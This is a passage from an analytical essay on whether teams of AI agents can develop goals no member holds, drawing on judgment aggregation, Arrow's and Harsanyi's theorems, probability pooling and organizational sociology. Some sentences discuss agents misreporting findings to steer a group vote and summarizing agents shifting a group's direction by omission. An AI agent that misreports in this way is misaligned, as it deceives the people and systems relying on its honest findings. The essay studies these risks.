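The proof uses a group of three members. One accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. P, Q, and "not both P and Q" therefore have two supporters each. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, but the group has not accepted P.

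For a larger odd number of members, we can add pairs in which one member accepts both P and Q and the other accepts neither. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so the argument still works. For an even number, we can have half the members accept both P and Q and the other half accept neither. "P and Q" and its negation then have equal support, so the group must accept both of them or neither. The proof doesn't depend on a majority threshold, so requiring two thirds of the votes doesn't avoid the problem.

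Systematicity is the easiest condition to attack. Mongin imagines two people who disagree about balancing the budget and about legalizing marijuana. If the group sides with the first person on the budget, systematicity requires it to side with her on marijuana too, even though the two issues are unrelated. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, says that researchers gave up the condition early because it was too strong.

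The problem remains even if the group may use different rules for different propositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and List showed in 2007 that when the questions are sufficiently connected, only dictatorship decides each proposition solely from the votes on it, keeps every unanimous judgment, and always produces rational group judgments. In a dictatorship, the group adopts one fixed member's views whatever the others think.

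Mongin's own theorem is more relevant to the factory. He requires separate decisions only on basic propositions, such as p, q and r, and lets the group work out the rest. The group must still adopt every unanimous judgment, including those on compound propositions. Again, dictatorship is the only rule that meets the requirements if the questions are connected in the right way.

The factory's agents would face such a set of questions if they had to judge p, q and r, whether all three hold, and whether at least one holds. They could protect their unanimous refusal to stockpile by letting any agent veto any premise. But suppose each agent accepts exactly one premise, and no two accept the same one. They all agree that at least one premise holds, but their vetoes defeat all three, so the group concludes that none holds. By Mongin's theorem, any voting rule that settles these basic questions one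 at a time will, for some combination of views, make the group reach a conclusion that every member rejects, unless the rule makes one agent the dictator.

The theorem doesn't tell us how often such combinations occur, or whether a group will act on the result.

### Ways out, and which ones protect a unanimous membership

Groups do take consistent positions, so in practice they give up at least one of the conditions. Which conditions they give up affects whether the group can take a position that every member rejects.

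Voting on premises gives up systematicity, because the group derives its conclusion instead of voting on it. The group can then accept a conclusion that every member rejects, as in the factory example, or reject one that every member accepts. Slavkovik gives an example of the second case, in which a conclusion holds if any one of four premises does. Three agents all accept the conclusion, each because of a different premise, but no premise wins a majority, so the group rejects the conclusion.

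Someone must also decide in advance what counts as a premise, as *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (2015) notes. In the case of the three judges, for example, *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and Mongin, 2010) treats the contract, the breach and the liability all as premises. The majority vote is then yes on the contract, yes on the breach and no on liability. To be consistent, the court has to reject the legal rule connecting them, which every judge accepts.

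A group can also decide issues in sequence and let earlier decisions limit later ones. If the purchasing agents vote on p, q and r first, they accept all three and so have to stockpile. If they vote on stockpiling first, they unanimously reject it, then accept p and q, and then have to reject r even though two of them believe it. Both orders give a consistent result, so whoever sets the order effectively chooses whether to overrule two agents on r or all three on stockpiling.

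Distance-based rules choose the consistent set of judgments that is closest to the members' judgments overall. The usual measure, the Hamming distance, counts the answers on which two sets differ. Accepting all three premises and stockpiling differs from each agent's view on two answers, the premise that agent rejects and the decision, for a total of six. Agent A's view differs from B's and C's on two answers each, for a total of four, and the totals for B's and C's views are also four. The group therefore refuses to stockpile, but needs a tie-breaker to settle whose reasons it accepts.

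The economists Duddy and Piggins object that this counts some disagreements twice, because if Agent A changed its mind about p, it would have to change its decision as well. Duddy and Piggins instead count the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one set of judgments into another. By this measure, stockpiling is one change away from each agent's view, a total of three, while Agent A's view still scores four, so the group stockpiles. Whether the group goes against all its members therefore depends on how disagreement is counted, a choice few people would notice in a piece of software.

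The average-voter rule avoids this by choosing, from the sets of judgments that members submitted, the one closest to all of them. Any judgment that everyone shares is in every submitted set, so the group always keeps it.

The group can also give up completeness and leave some questions open. If the agents adopt only what all of them accept, they refuse to stockpile and take no position on p, q or r. A less strict rule is to require a supermajority. With k premises, suppose each one needs more than (k − 1)/k of the votes to pass. If they all pass, fewer than 1/k of the members reject any one premise, so those who reject at least one can't make up the whole group, and at least one member accepts every premise. In the factory, each premise would need more than two thirds of the votes, so two out of three wouldn't be enough. Both rules can leave the group undecided, and List and Pettit warn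 that a group which can act only when its members largely agree may be unable to get anything done.

Two other ways out also protect unanimity, because the group ends up with the views of a single member. One is to give a leader authority over the result. The other works when the members can be arranged from left to right so that, for each proposition, all the supporters are on one side of all the opponents. In an odd-numbered group, majority voting then gives the views of the member in the middle. The three purchasing agents can't be arranged this way, because each is the only opponent of some premise, so all three would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

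### Estimates with many possible values

Agents often have to estimate a quantity instead of answering yes or no. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) extends the theory to such judgments. It begins with an experiment reported by the statistician Francis Galton in 1907, in which about 800 people at a fair guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess, the middle one when all the guesses are listed in order, was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

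When a group estimates several connected quantities, the median estimates can be inconsistent with each other. In one example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, which must equal the product of the other two. Each expert's figures are consistent. The median estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers imply a total of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of the total is €2,900 billion. Averaging the experts' estimates also gives inconsistent figures.

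Dietrich and List prove that this inconsistency is hard to avoid. Their theorem covers problems in which a constraint connects three or more quantities and can't be reduced to constraints on pairs. No rule can then accept every combination of consistent estimates, always give consistent results, treat members equally and also meet three further conditions:

- If the group splits into two camps, each behind its own set of estimates, the rule favors neither set over the other.
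- The group's estimate of each quantity depends only on the members' estimates of that quantity.
- The result doesn't change when a member comes to agree with it.

Dietrich and List also examine manipulation, in which members misreport their views to move the result. If a group averages its estimates, a member who thinks the average is too low can raise it by exaggerating. This doesn't work if the group uses the median, because a member whose estimate is already above the median can't raise it by going higher. But they show that for connected quantities, no rule can prevent manipulation while also being consistent, treating members equally, favoring neither of two camps and accepting all combinations of estimates.

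They must still get the right answer. If members judge independently, are equally reliable, and are each less than 50% likely to overestimate and less than 50% likely to underestimate, the chance that the median is exactly right rises toward 100% as the group grows. Inconsistencies also become less likely, because the true values are consistent with one another. Dietrich and List consider these assumptions very unrealistic, partly because members share evidence that may mislead all of them. In a more realistic model, where members only tend to be reliable, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy usually levels off below 100%. This limit matters for groups of AI agents that are copies of one model, since adding more copies does little to correct a mistake they all make.

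One repair they discuss is to take medians only for the basic quantities and calculate the others from them. This guarantees consistency, but the group's calculated answers can be far from its members' judgments. Suppose the number of chips the factory needs equals the number of machines, times the chips each machine uses per month, times the length of a shortage in months.

| | Machines | Chips per machine per month | Months | Chips needed |
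|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100 | 10 | 6 | 6,000 |
| Agent B | 200 | 5 | 6 | 6,000 |
| Agent C | 200 | 10 | 3 | 6,000 |
| Median of the basic quantities | 200 | 10 | 6 | 12,000 |

All three agents think the factory needs 6,000 chips, but the group orders 12,000. Averaging the basic quantities would give about 6,900, so the median's resistance to extreme values makes the result worse here.

Dietrich and List intend their analysis to cover non-human groups. Animals that choose a direction of travel or a nest site combine their judgments by "voting with one's feet", without any formal procedure. Inconsistency is less of a concern for them insofar as they don't decide several connected questions. The paper mentions combining the inputs of several AI agents as another application but reports no experiment on it. AI agents that plan purchases or write software face connected questions, so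 inconsistency is more of a concern for them, as it is for committees.

### Votes and partial findings in AI systems

Slavkovik wrote in 2016 that software agents would need ways to agree on what to believe, which goal to pursue and which plan to choose. People usually talk until they reach some agreement, which Slavkovik thought artificial agents could not yet do. Agents based on language models can now discuss a decision, so a group of them doesn't have to vote on each question separately.

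Some systems will still come close to premise voting. Suppose three agents check a proposed software change against a list of ten requirements, and the system releases the change if every requirement gets at least two votes. If each agent passes each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, then about 13% of the time the system will release a change in which every agent found a fault. With only three requirements, this happens about 0.3% of the time. Real agents often make the same mistakes, especially if they are copies of one model, which would probably reduce these figures. Agents with different tools or information would disagree more often.

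The result also depends on what the agents are trying to do. In the factory, any one of them could prevent the stockpile by lying about a second premise. For example, if Agent A also votes against q, q fails two to one. Agents that care about the final decision therefore have a reason to misreport. Agents that only report their findings honestly will let the stockpile go ahead, so they make this kind of unwanted group decision more likely.

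In many systems, agents pass on findings without voting, as the two that inspected the bridge did. The List–Pettit theorem doesn't apply to these systems directly, because the agents don't each judge every question. The group can still decide something that no member would have chosen if it had known all the facts. But if a coordinating agent, rather than a simple program, makes the decision, one member does favor it.

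*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a different way to handle disagreement, in which agents represent lawmakers' recorded positions and a language model gathers those positions into a joint statement. The agents then read the statement and identify what the model should keep, add or correct. A similar step in the factory would let all three agents object to the stockpile before anyone placed an order, but it would protect them only if the system had to act on their objections.

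Discussion can also produce the same inconsistency within a single agent. *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (2014) finds this in a model of agents that update connected beliefs in response to one another's views. A purchasing agent that adopted the majority view on each question separately would accept all three premises and still refuse to stockpile.

Experiments with language models give mixed evidence about whether discussion would help. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports four studies with small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Discussion improved the group's judgments more than combining separate answers did, as long as the models came from different families. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) examined 1,980 five-agent discussions on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. Flechtner measured consistency between agents, roughly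 whether agents that agree about the reasons also agree about what to do. Discussion increased this consistency only slightly, and mostly on tractable questions rather than ethically contested ones. Neither paper tests the discursive dilemma.

Experimenters could test this directly by giving three language-model agents different evidence, so that each rejects a different premise, and comparing what the group does when it votes on the premises, votes on the conclusion, or talks first. To find out whether the decision had become a goal, they would then have to block the group's first attempt to carry out the decision and see whether the group found another way.

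## What theorems on combining preferences allow a group to want

Groups can combine their members' preferences as well as their judgments, and a stable preference is closer to a goal than a judgment is. Economists have proved several theorems that limit which preferences a group can end up with, but each theorem applies only to groups that meet its conditions, and groups of AI agents often don't.

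### Groups without a stable ranking

Suppose three AI agents have to choose a layout for a warehouse. Agent 1 ranks the layouts A, B, C from best to worst, Agent 2 ranks them B, C, A, and Agent 3 ranks them C, A, B. Two agents prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this pattern, known as a Condorcet cycle, in the eighteenth century. The group has no favorite layout, because whichever one it picks, a majority prefers another. No utility function can describe such a group, since A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A.

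A group like this can look as if it has a goal even though its choice depends on the order of the votes. If the agents vote on A and B first and then put the winner against C, they choose C every time. But if they start with B and C, they choose A, and if they start with A and C, they choose B. The group isn't steering toward C, so it fails the first condition of the two-part test.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a better voting rule can't remove the problem in general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, no rule for ranking three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

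- The rule works for every combination of members' rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every member strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group. This is a weak form of the Pareto condition.
- No member is a dictator.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

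A designer who wants a ranking has to give up some other property. The Borda count, for example, violates independence. Suppose five agents each give two points to their favorite option and one point to their second choice. Three of them rank the options A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with seven points to A's six. If C becomes unavailable and the agents vote again, A beats B by three votes to two, though no agent's preferences have changed. The group's goal therefore depends on whether C is available, even though the group never pursues C.

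Arrow's theorem doesn't imply that any particular group will have a cycle. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) uses the theorem appropriately, to explain why multi-agent systems must choose among imperfect decision procedures. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) reports experiments in which language-model agents negotiate over an allocation, and it attributes their failure to settle on a fully fair outcome to the theorem. But a theorem about rules that must handle every combination of rankings can't explain why two particular agents failed to agree. The paper also describes fairness as an emergent property of the negotiation rather than of any agent. An unintended outcome could be emergent in the same way, so showing that the agents steer toward fairness as a group would take further evidence.

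Even a consistent ranking stored in a file becomes a group's goal only if the group acts on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, "preference" is partly a technical term in this field, and using it doesn't imply that groups have desires.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Arrow's rules use only the order in which members rank the options. John Harsanyi also used the strength of their preferences, measured with gambles. If an agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B has a utility of 0.7 on a scale where A is 1 and C is 0.

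Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed what follows if a group meets these conditions:

- Every member chooses so as to maximize expected utility.
- The group does too.
- The members and the group assign the same probabilities to events.
- The group satisfies the Pareto condition. If all members are indifferent between two prospects, so is the group, and if some prefer one prospect and none prefer the other, the group prefers it too.

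The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, up to a constant:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) presents the proof for two members, the easiest case to follow. Each agent's utility is scaled so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. U(a, b) is the group's utility when Agent 1 gets utility a and Agent 2 gets utility b, with U(0, 0) set to 0.

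Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives the agents a and b, and tails gives both of them 0. In the other, heads gives Agent 1 a and Agent 2 0, while tails gives Agent 1 0 and Agent 2 b. Each agent faces the same chances either way, so both are indifferent. By the Pareto condition the group is indifferent too, and since it maximizes expected utility,

½U(a, b) + ½U(0, 0) = ½U(a, 0) + ½U(0, b)

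which gives U(a, b) = U(a, 0) + U(0, b).

When Agent 2 stays at 0, only Agent 1's preferences matter. Agent 1 is indifferent between getting utility a for certain and getting its best outcome with probability a and its worst otherwise. The group must be indifferent too, so U(a, 0) = a × U(1, 0). Likewise, U(0, b) = b × U(0, 1). The numbers U(1, 0) and U(0, 1) are the weights. Coulhon and Mongin (1989) point out that Harsanyi's first proof was faulty, but they and others have since proved the theorem.

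A group that ranks options by the weighted sum of its members' utilities can favor an option that no member ranks first. Suppose one agent gives options A, B and C utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0.7 and 1. If each agent has a weight of 1, the totals are 1, 1.4 and 1, so the group prefers B.

But the group can't care about a difference that none of its members cares about. If musicals and plays serve the theater's three agents equally well, every term in the sum is the same for both, and so is the total. This holds even under a weaker Pareto condition that only requires the group to share its members' unanimous indifference. Danan et al. note in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that some weights may then be negative. A group with only negative weights would oppose whatever its members unanimously wanted, but it still couldn't prefer one option to another if they were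 all indifferent between the two.

The Pareto condition comes close to assuming this result, so the result is less surprising than it looks. Harsanyi meant the condition to express individualism, with no appeal to "the separate interests of a superindividual state" (quoted by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk). Someone who thinks groups can have separate interests will reply that such groups violate the condition. The theorem therefore can't show that these groups don't exist, but it does show that we should look for them among groups that violate the condition.

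### How closely AI agents fit the conditions

Language models maximize expected utility only roughly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested them on choices between portfolios and found that their preferences were almost always transitive (a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), with scores from 0.957 to 1.000. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used a single utility ranking for each of seven models in each of four subject areas, and these rankings predicted 94.4% of new choices on average. But the same paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior, which matters here because a goal has to show up in behavior.

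The errors may not be random either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that several rankings describe a model's choices better than one ranking plus noise. If so, a single model is a little like a group. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) finds that models are less coherent than earlier work suggested when researchers vary the details of the statements the models choose between.

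*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found that the more capable ones had more transitive preferences, though part of the trend may come from weaker models' tendency to choose options by their position. So Harsanyi's condition on the members is a fair approximation, and it may be getting more accurate as models become more capable.

The conditions on the group are more doubtful, because few systems include any step that makes the group maximize expected utility or follow its members' unanimous preferences. The theorem applies easily to copies of one model that all have the same utility function and beliefs, if the group satisfies the Pareto condition. But the weighted sum then gives the group that same utility function, so its goal is one that its members share.

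### Members who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that all members assign the same probabilities. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, showed that if members differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, then apart from special cases, no group that maximizes expected utility can satisfy the full Pareto condition. If the group only has to satisfy weaker versions of the condition, Mongin found that one member generally becomes a kind of dictator.

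*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) illustrates the conflict with two gentlemen deciding whether to fight a duel. Each rates winning at 1 and not fighting at 0. The first rates losing at −5, while the second, who cares mainly about his honor, rates it at 0. Each is 85% sure that he would win. The duel is worth 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 to the first man and 0.85 to the second, so both want to fight.

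Suppose the group averages the men's utilities and probabilities. A win for the first man has a group utility of 0.5 and a win for the second has −2. Each man's chance of winning averages 50%, so the duel is worth −0.75 to the group. The group therefore refuses a fight that both members want. Their agreement was spurious in the sense described in the previous section, because it depended on each man believing the other was wrong.

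A group may also overrule its members because it has combined what they know. Suppose a pump breaks if both its valves stick. One agent has seen the left valve stick and thinks there is a 10% chance that the right one is stuck too. Another agent has seen the right valve stick and thinks the same about the left. Both would rather keep the pump running, but a group that combined their evidence would stop it. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls such cases "complementary ignorance". These cases should be common in AI teams, since even copies of one model see different files and messages. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that such agents can hold information the rest of the system cannot see.

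Dietrich also asks whether a group can learn consistently. In the duel, much of the second man's confidence comes from the chance that he has a better weapon. If both men learn that he doesn't, the duel is worth −0.19 to the group when it averages their new probabilities, but 0.08 when it updates its old average by the usual rule of probability. The group's decision depends on whether it combines the men's views before or after they learn this, so it can't rely on itself to follow a plan it made earlier.

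The group avoids this if it combines probabilities geometrically, which means multiplying the two men's probabilities for each possibility, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to add up to one. The value of the duel then rises from −0.74 to 0.01 whichever way the group does the calculation. Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, only groups that combine utilities by a weighted sum and probabilities geometrically can be rational both at one moment and over time. A rational group agent is therefore possible, and although its values come from its members' utilities, it will sometimes overrule its members even when they all agree.

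Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, kept the Pareto condition and gave up fixed weights instead. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each assigns a utility of 30 to a whole cake, 20 to half and 0 to none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement, which works like a bet.

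No fixed weights would make the robot act this way. Critch shows that under any policy that both owners can't improve on, a member's weight has to change in proportion to how well that member predicted what the robot saw:

new weight of member j ∝ old weight of member j × the probability j gave to the observations

If Alice and Bob start out equal, red gives Alice nine times Bob's weight, and the robot hands her the cake.

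An observer who measured the robot's goals before and after would think they had changed, though neither owner wants anything new. The apparent goal of a team of AI agents that agreed on a policy in advance could shift in the same way, so such a shift is weak evidence that a group has acquired a goal of its own. Critch assumes that the members know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which he admits is unrealistic when one of them has seen something the other hasn't. Sharing the information may then be better for both than betting on it.

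### Groups that break the Pareto condition

A group can fail to do what all its members prefer. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each member does what is best for itself, and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose two agents share a computing cluster and each wants to finish as many of its own jobs as possible. If neither marks its jobs as urgent, each finishes three. If only one does, it finishes four and the other finishes none. If both do, the scheduler spends so much time switching between jobs that each finishes only one. Each agent finishes one more job by marking its jobs as urgent, whatever the other does, so both do it. If we infer the group's preferences from its behavior, the group prefers finishing one job each to finishing three each, even though both members prefer three each.

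This outcome survives some disturbances. If an operator removes the urgent marks, the agents put them back. But if an agent loses two finished jobs for marking jobs urgent, both agents stop, and nothing in the group restores the old result. Each agent was pursuing its own target, and neither intended the poor outcome. By contrast, sellers' agents that keep prices high together may all prefer that outcome, so price collusion need not violate the Pareto condition among the sellers.

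The actor–critic pair from the first section is a better candidate. The actor's goal is high predictions, and the critic's is accurate ones. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 10 in two outcomes, but the real reward is 5 in one and 15 in the other. The actor is indifferent between them because the prediction is the same, and the critic is indifferent if it counts only the size of its error. But if the pair's goal is high reward, the pair prefers the outcome with 15. No weighted sum of the members' utilities gives this preference, so the pair violates the Pareto condition, as voting on premises can.

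The pair therefore has the kind of goal that Harsanyi's conditions exclude. The goal comes from how the pair's parts affect each other as they learn, which a theorem about adding up preferences leaves out.

### Markets that no single buyer resembles

A market combines the choices of many buyers without a vote. Economists often treat the result as the choice of one "representative" buyer. This isn't always possible, but when it is, we can describe a market of AI agents as if it were one agent with preferences.

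A group's combined purchases can't always be treated as the choices of a single consistent buyer, even if every member is consistent. Suppose two AI agents each have $20 a day to spend on processor time and storage. Agent 1 needs 8 hours of processor time and spends the rest on storage. Agent 2 needs 8 units of storage and spends the rest on processor time.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an hour | $2 | $1 |
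| Price of a unit of storage | $1 | $2 |
| Agent 1 buys | 8 hours, 4 units | 8 hours, 6 units |
| Agent 2 buys | 6 hours, 8 units | 4 hours, 8 units |
| Total | 14 hours, 12 units | 12 hours, 14 units |
| Cost of the other day's total | $38 | $38 |

The agents spend $40 a day between them. On each day, they could have bought the other day's combined purchases for $38. A single buyer who made these choices would be contradicting itself, because it would have chosen each bundle over the other when the other was cheaper. Neither agent contradicts itself, because neither could afford its preferred bundle on both days.

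Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1970s how little consistency carries over. *What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes* (2012) describes their theorems as asking about a whole market what economists had already asked about one buyer, namely whether some set of preferences could account for its demand. The theorems concern excess demand, which is what people want to have minus what they already own. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains that only three properties carry over from ordinary individuals to the total:

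- Excess demand changes smoothly as prices change, without jumps.
- Its total value at current prices is zero, because people can buy only what they can pay for.
- It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu showed that any function with these properties is the total excess demand of some collection of ordinary buyers, as long as no price gets too close to zero. So knowing that every agent in a market has consistent goals tells us very little about whether the market will look like an agent.

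Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, find that a representative who inherits the structure of the members' preferences exists only under very restrictive assumptions. Even when a market behaves like a single buyer, that representative buyer can prefer one situation to another while every real buyer prefers the opposite, as in an example by Michael Jerison that Kirman reports. This can happen because the representative's preferences concern totals, and the same total can be good or bad for everyone depending on how it is divided. *Individual vs. Aggregate Preferences* shows that a market made up entirely of risk seekers can behave as if it were averse to risk.

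The representative buyer in these cases is often only a summary of past behavior. Kirman points out that a change of policy can affect members differently, so the representative that fit the market before may not fit it afterward. If a description stops fitting when circumstances change, it is poor evidence that the group has a goal no member holds.

### Agents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, instead describe an agent's goals as a list of probabilities for possible outcomes. An agent gives a high probability to outcomes it favors, as a hungry agent would to outcomes in which it gets food. The paper is mainly about the parts of a single neural network, but the mathematics also covers separate agents that combine their probabilities.

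In logarithmic pooling, the group multiplies its members' probabilities for each outcome, each raised to the power of that member's weight, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

The weights β add up to one, and Z is the rescaling factor. This is the geometric rule that Dietrich uses for beliefs. In linear pooling, the group takes an ordinary weighted average instead.

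To measure whether a member gains from joining, Lee and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability it gives to an outcome as its utility. They chose this measure because language models learn by maximizing the log-probability of the text they train on. A member's gain is its average utility under the group's probabilities minus its average utility under its own:

Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o)

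With equal weights, an invented pair of members gives this result:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Member 2 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Square root of the product | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Group, after rescaling | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The group favors the third outcome, which neither member ranks first. Member 1's average utility falls from about −0.82 under its own probabilities to about −1.40 under the group's, a loss of about 0.58. Member 2 loses the same amount. Each faces a 25% chance of an outcome to which it assigned only 5%.

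Lee and colleagues prove that when there are only two outcomes, two members with different probabilities can never both gain from forming a group. The group's probability lies between theirs. If they favor the same outcome, the group is less sure of it than the more confident member is, and that member loses. If they favor opposite outcomes, the group gives each member's favored outcome a lower probability than that member does, and both lose.

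With three or more outcomes, all members can gain. The proof uses a group whose members all strongly favor the same outcome, but each has a different second choice that the others consider very unlikely. For example, members with probabilities (0.80, 0.19, 0.01) and (0.80, 0.01, 0.19) pool to about (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), and each gains about 0.03. Pooling makes the common favorite more likely and reduces the probability of each member's second choice from 0.19 to about 0.05. For some groups, however, no choice of positive weights makes every member gain.

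Linear pooling cannot make one member better off without making another worse off. Lee and colleagues compare it to letting a randomly chosen member decide, which can be very bad for the others. In the invented example, linear pooling gives (0.325, 0.325, 0.35), and each member loses about 0.68.

A compromise that no member ranks first can still benefit every member. Suppose two members each assign probabilities of 0.30, 0.21 and 0.21 to three private outcomes, about 0.28 to a common outcome, and one in a million to each of the other's private outcomes. Logarithmic pooling gives the common outcome a probability of about 99%, and both members gain about 0.03. The loss in the table therefore came from the particular probabilities of the members there, not from compromise itself.

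This measure may not capture what an agent wants. An agent that expects to fail gives failure a high probability, so the measure would count failure as good for that agent. The measure works best for a system that acts by sampling from its own probabilities, because such a system tends to bring about the outcomes it rates as likely. Lee and colleagues present their results as a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have identified such parts in any real model.

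Logarithmic pooling has the same limit as Harsanyi's sums. The logarithm of the group's probability is a weighted sum of the members' log-probabilities, plus a constant. So if every member considers two outcomes equally likely, or considers one more likely than the other, the group does too.

### Which group goals the theorems exclude

These theorems all allow a group to pursue an outcome that no member ranks first. Weighted sums and pooled probabilities easily produce such compromises.

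The theorems also allow a group to have goals that no member knows about, because the members' preferences can be combined without any member seeing the result. In the pooling example, if each member knows only its own probabilities, neither can tell that the group favors the third outcome.

A group that meets Harsanyi's conditions can't value an outcome for its own sake if no member wants it, and it can't favor something all its members would avoid. If the members disagree about the facts, a rational group may choose a plan that all of them reject, but its aims still come from its members' aims. A group can have an aim to which every member is indifferent only if it breaks the Pareto condition, as the actor–critic pair does.

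A researcher could look for such a group by offering it two outcomes that all its members rate equally. Even an indifferent group has to choose one, so choosing the same one every time might only be a habit for breaking ties. The researcher could then make the favored outcome slightly worse for every member. A group that was only breaking ties would switch to the other outcome, while a group with a goal of its own would accept some loss to its members to keep pursuing it. The theater's agents match one another's columns only to break ties, so they would give up musicals as soon as plays sold slightly better.

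## Evidence from human organizations

Political parties, hospitals and companies often end up doing something their founders did not intend. For more than a century, sociologists and economists have studied how this happens, mostly through case studies and theoretical arguments. They usually paid less attention to whether anyone inside the organization was pursuing the result, so we have to apply the two-part test to their cases.

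People at work often pursue aims that they don't care about privately. According to *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), Simon, who studied how organizations make decisions, defined an organization as a pattern of communications and relations that gives its members many of the goals behind their decisions. A tax clerk with no private interest in collecting taxes may still be inventive about finding unpaid ones, and so holds that goal while at work. The fact that staff would stop work without pay therefore doesn't show that their organization has a goal none of them holds.

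### Organizations that become ends in themselves

Before the First World War, the German Social Democratic Party had a revolutionary program and a large paid staff. The sociologist Robert Michels was an active member from 1902 to 1907. In his 1911 book, excerpted in *Oligarchy* (1970), he explains how such a party can come to serve its own officials.

A party with thousands of members can't discuss every question together, so it appoints delegates. At first the members control them closely. In the early Italian farm workers' leagues, every member had to sign a written authority before a leader could negotiate with employers. As the work becomes more complicated, the party needs people who know the law and can speak well, and it starts to pay them. These officials are hard to replace, and many don't want to go back to their old jobs. Of 141 students at a party training school in Berlin, 52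 already worked for the labor movement, 49 got jobs in it straight after the course, and 40 had to return to manual labor. Michels noted that those who went back tended to resent the party.

Officials who depend on the party have a reason to avoid anything that might destroy it, including revolution. According to *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, the organization became an end in itself for the party's small elite.

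To protect their position, officials in some places took turns nominating one another as delegates to party congresses. They were also suspicious of the Young Socialist movement when it appeared. When they found they couldn't suppress it, they took charge of it through a committee that gave the Young Socialists only four of the twelve seats. This looks like steering, so the party plausibly meets the first condition. But the officials themselves wanted to keep the party and their places in it, so some of its members held the goal.

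Michels called this tendency a law, which is more than his evidence supports. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) criticizes his theory but accepts that professional officials tend to take over large parties. The tendency has exceptions, such as the American printers' union that Lipset, Trow and Coleman studied in *Union Democracy* (1956), where two internal parties had competed for office for decades.

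AI agents have no salaries to protect or factory jobs to fear, so Michels's argument about numbers applies to them more easily than his argument about leaders' self-interest. He doubted that ten thousand people could deliberate together. OpenAI's group had about that many agents, and they probably sent too many messages for each agent to read them all. Some agents would have to summarize for the rest, and they could shift the group's direction by what they left out. But if they did this to pursue a goal, it would again be a goal that some members held.

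The sociologist Robert Merton described a less self-interested process in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). An office needs its staff to follow rules reliably, so it promotes people who do. These people come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even where doing so defeats the rules' purpose, which Merton called the displacement of goals. He gave the example of Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Officials refused Balchen American citizenship because his time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence in the United States.

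Merton's essay is an argument with illustrations. The officials he describes fail both parts of the test, because each official values the rule, and an office that applies a rule regardless of the result isn't adjusting its behavior to reach an outcome. Merton thought careers helped cause this rigidity, but a language model could pick up an equally rigid habit in training, and a team of copies would then apply it everywhere at once.

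### Stated and operative goals

The sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished an organization's official goals from its operative goals in *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961). Official goals appear in charters and annual reports, while operative goals are the ends the organization's actual policies serve. A hospital that promises good care still has to decide how much to spend on research, prevention and patients who can't pay.

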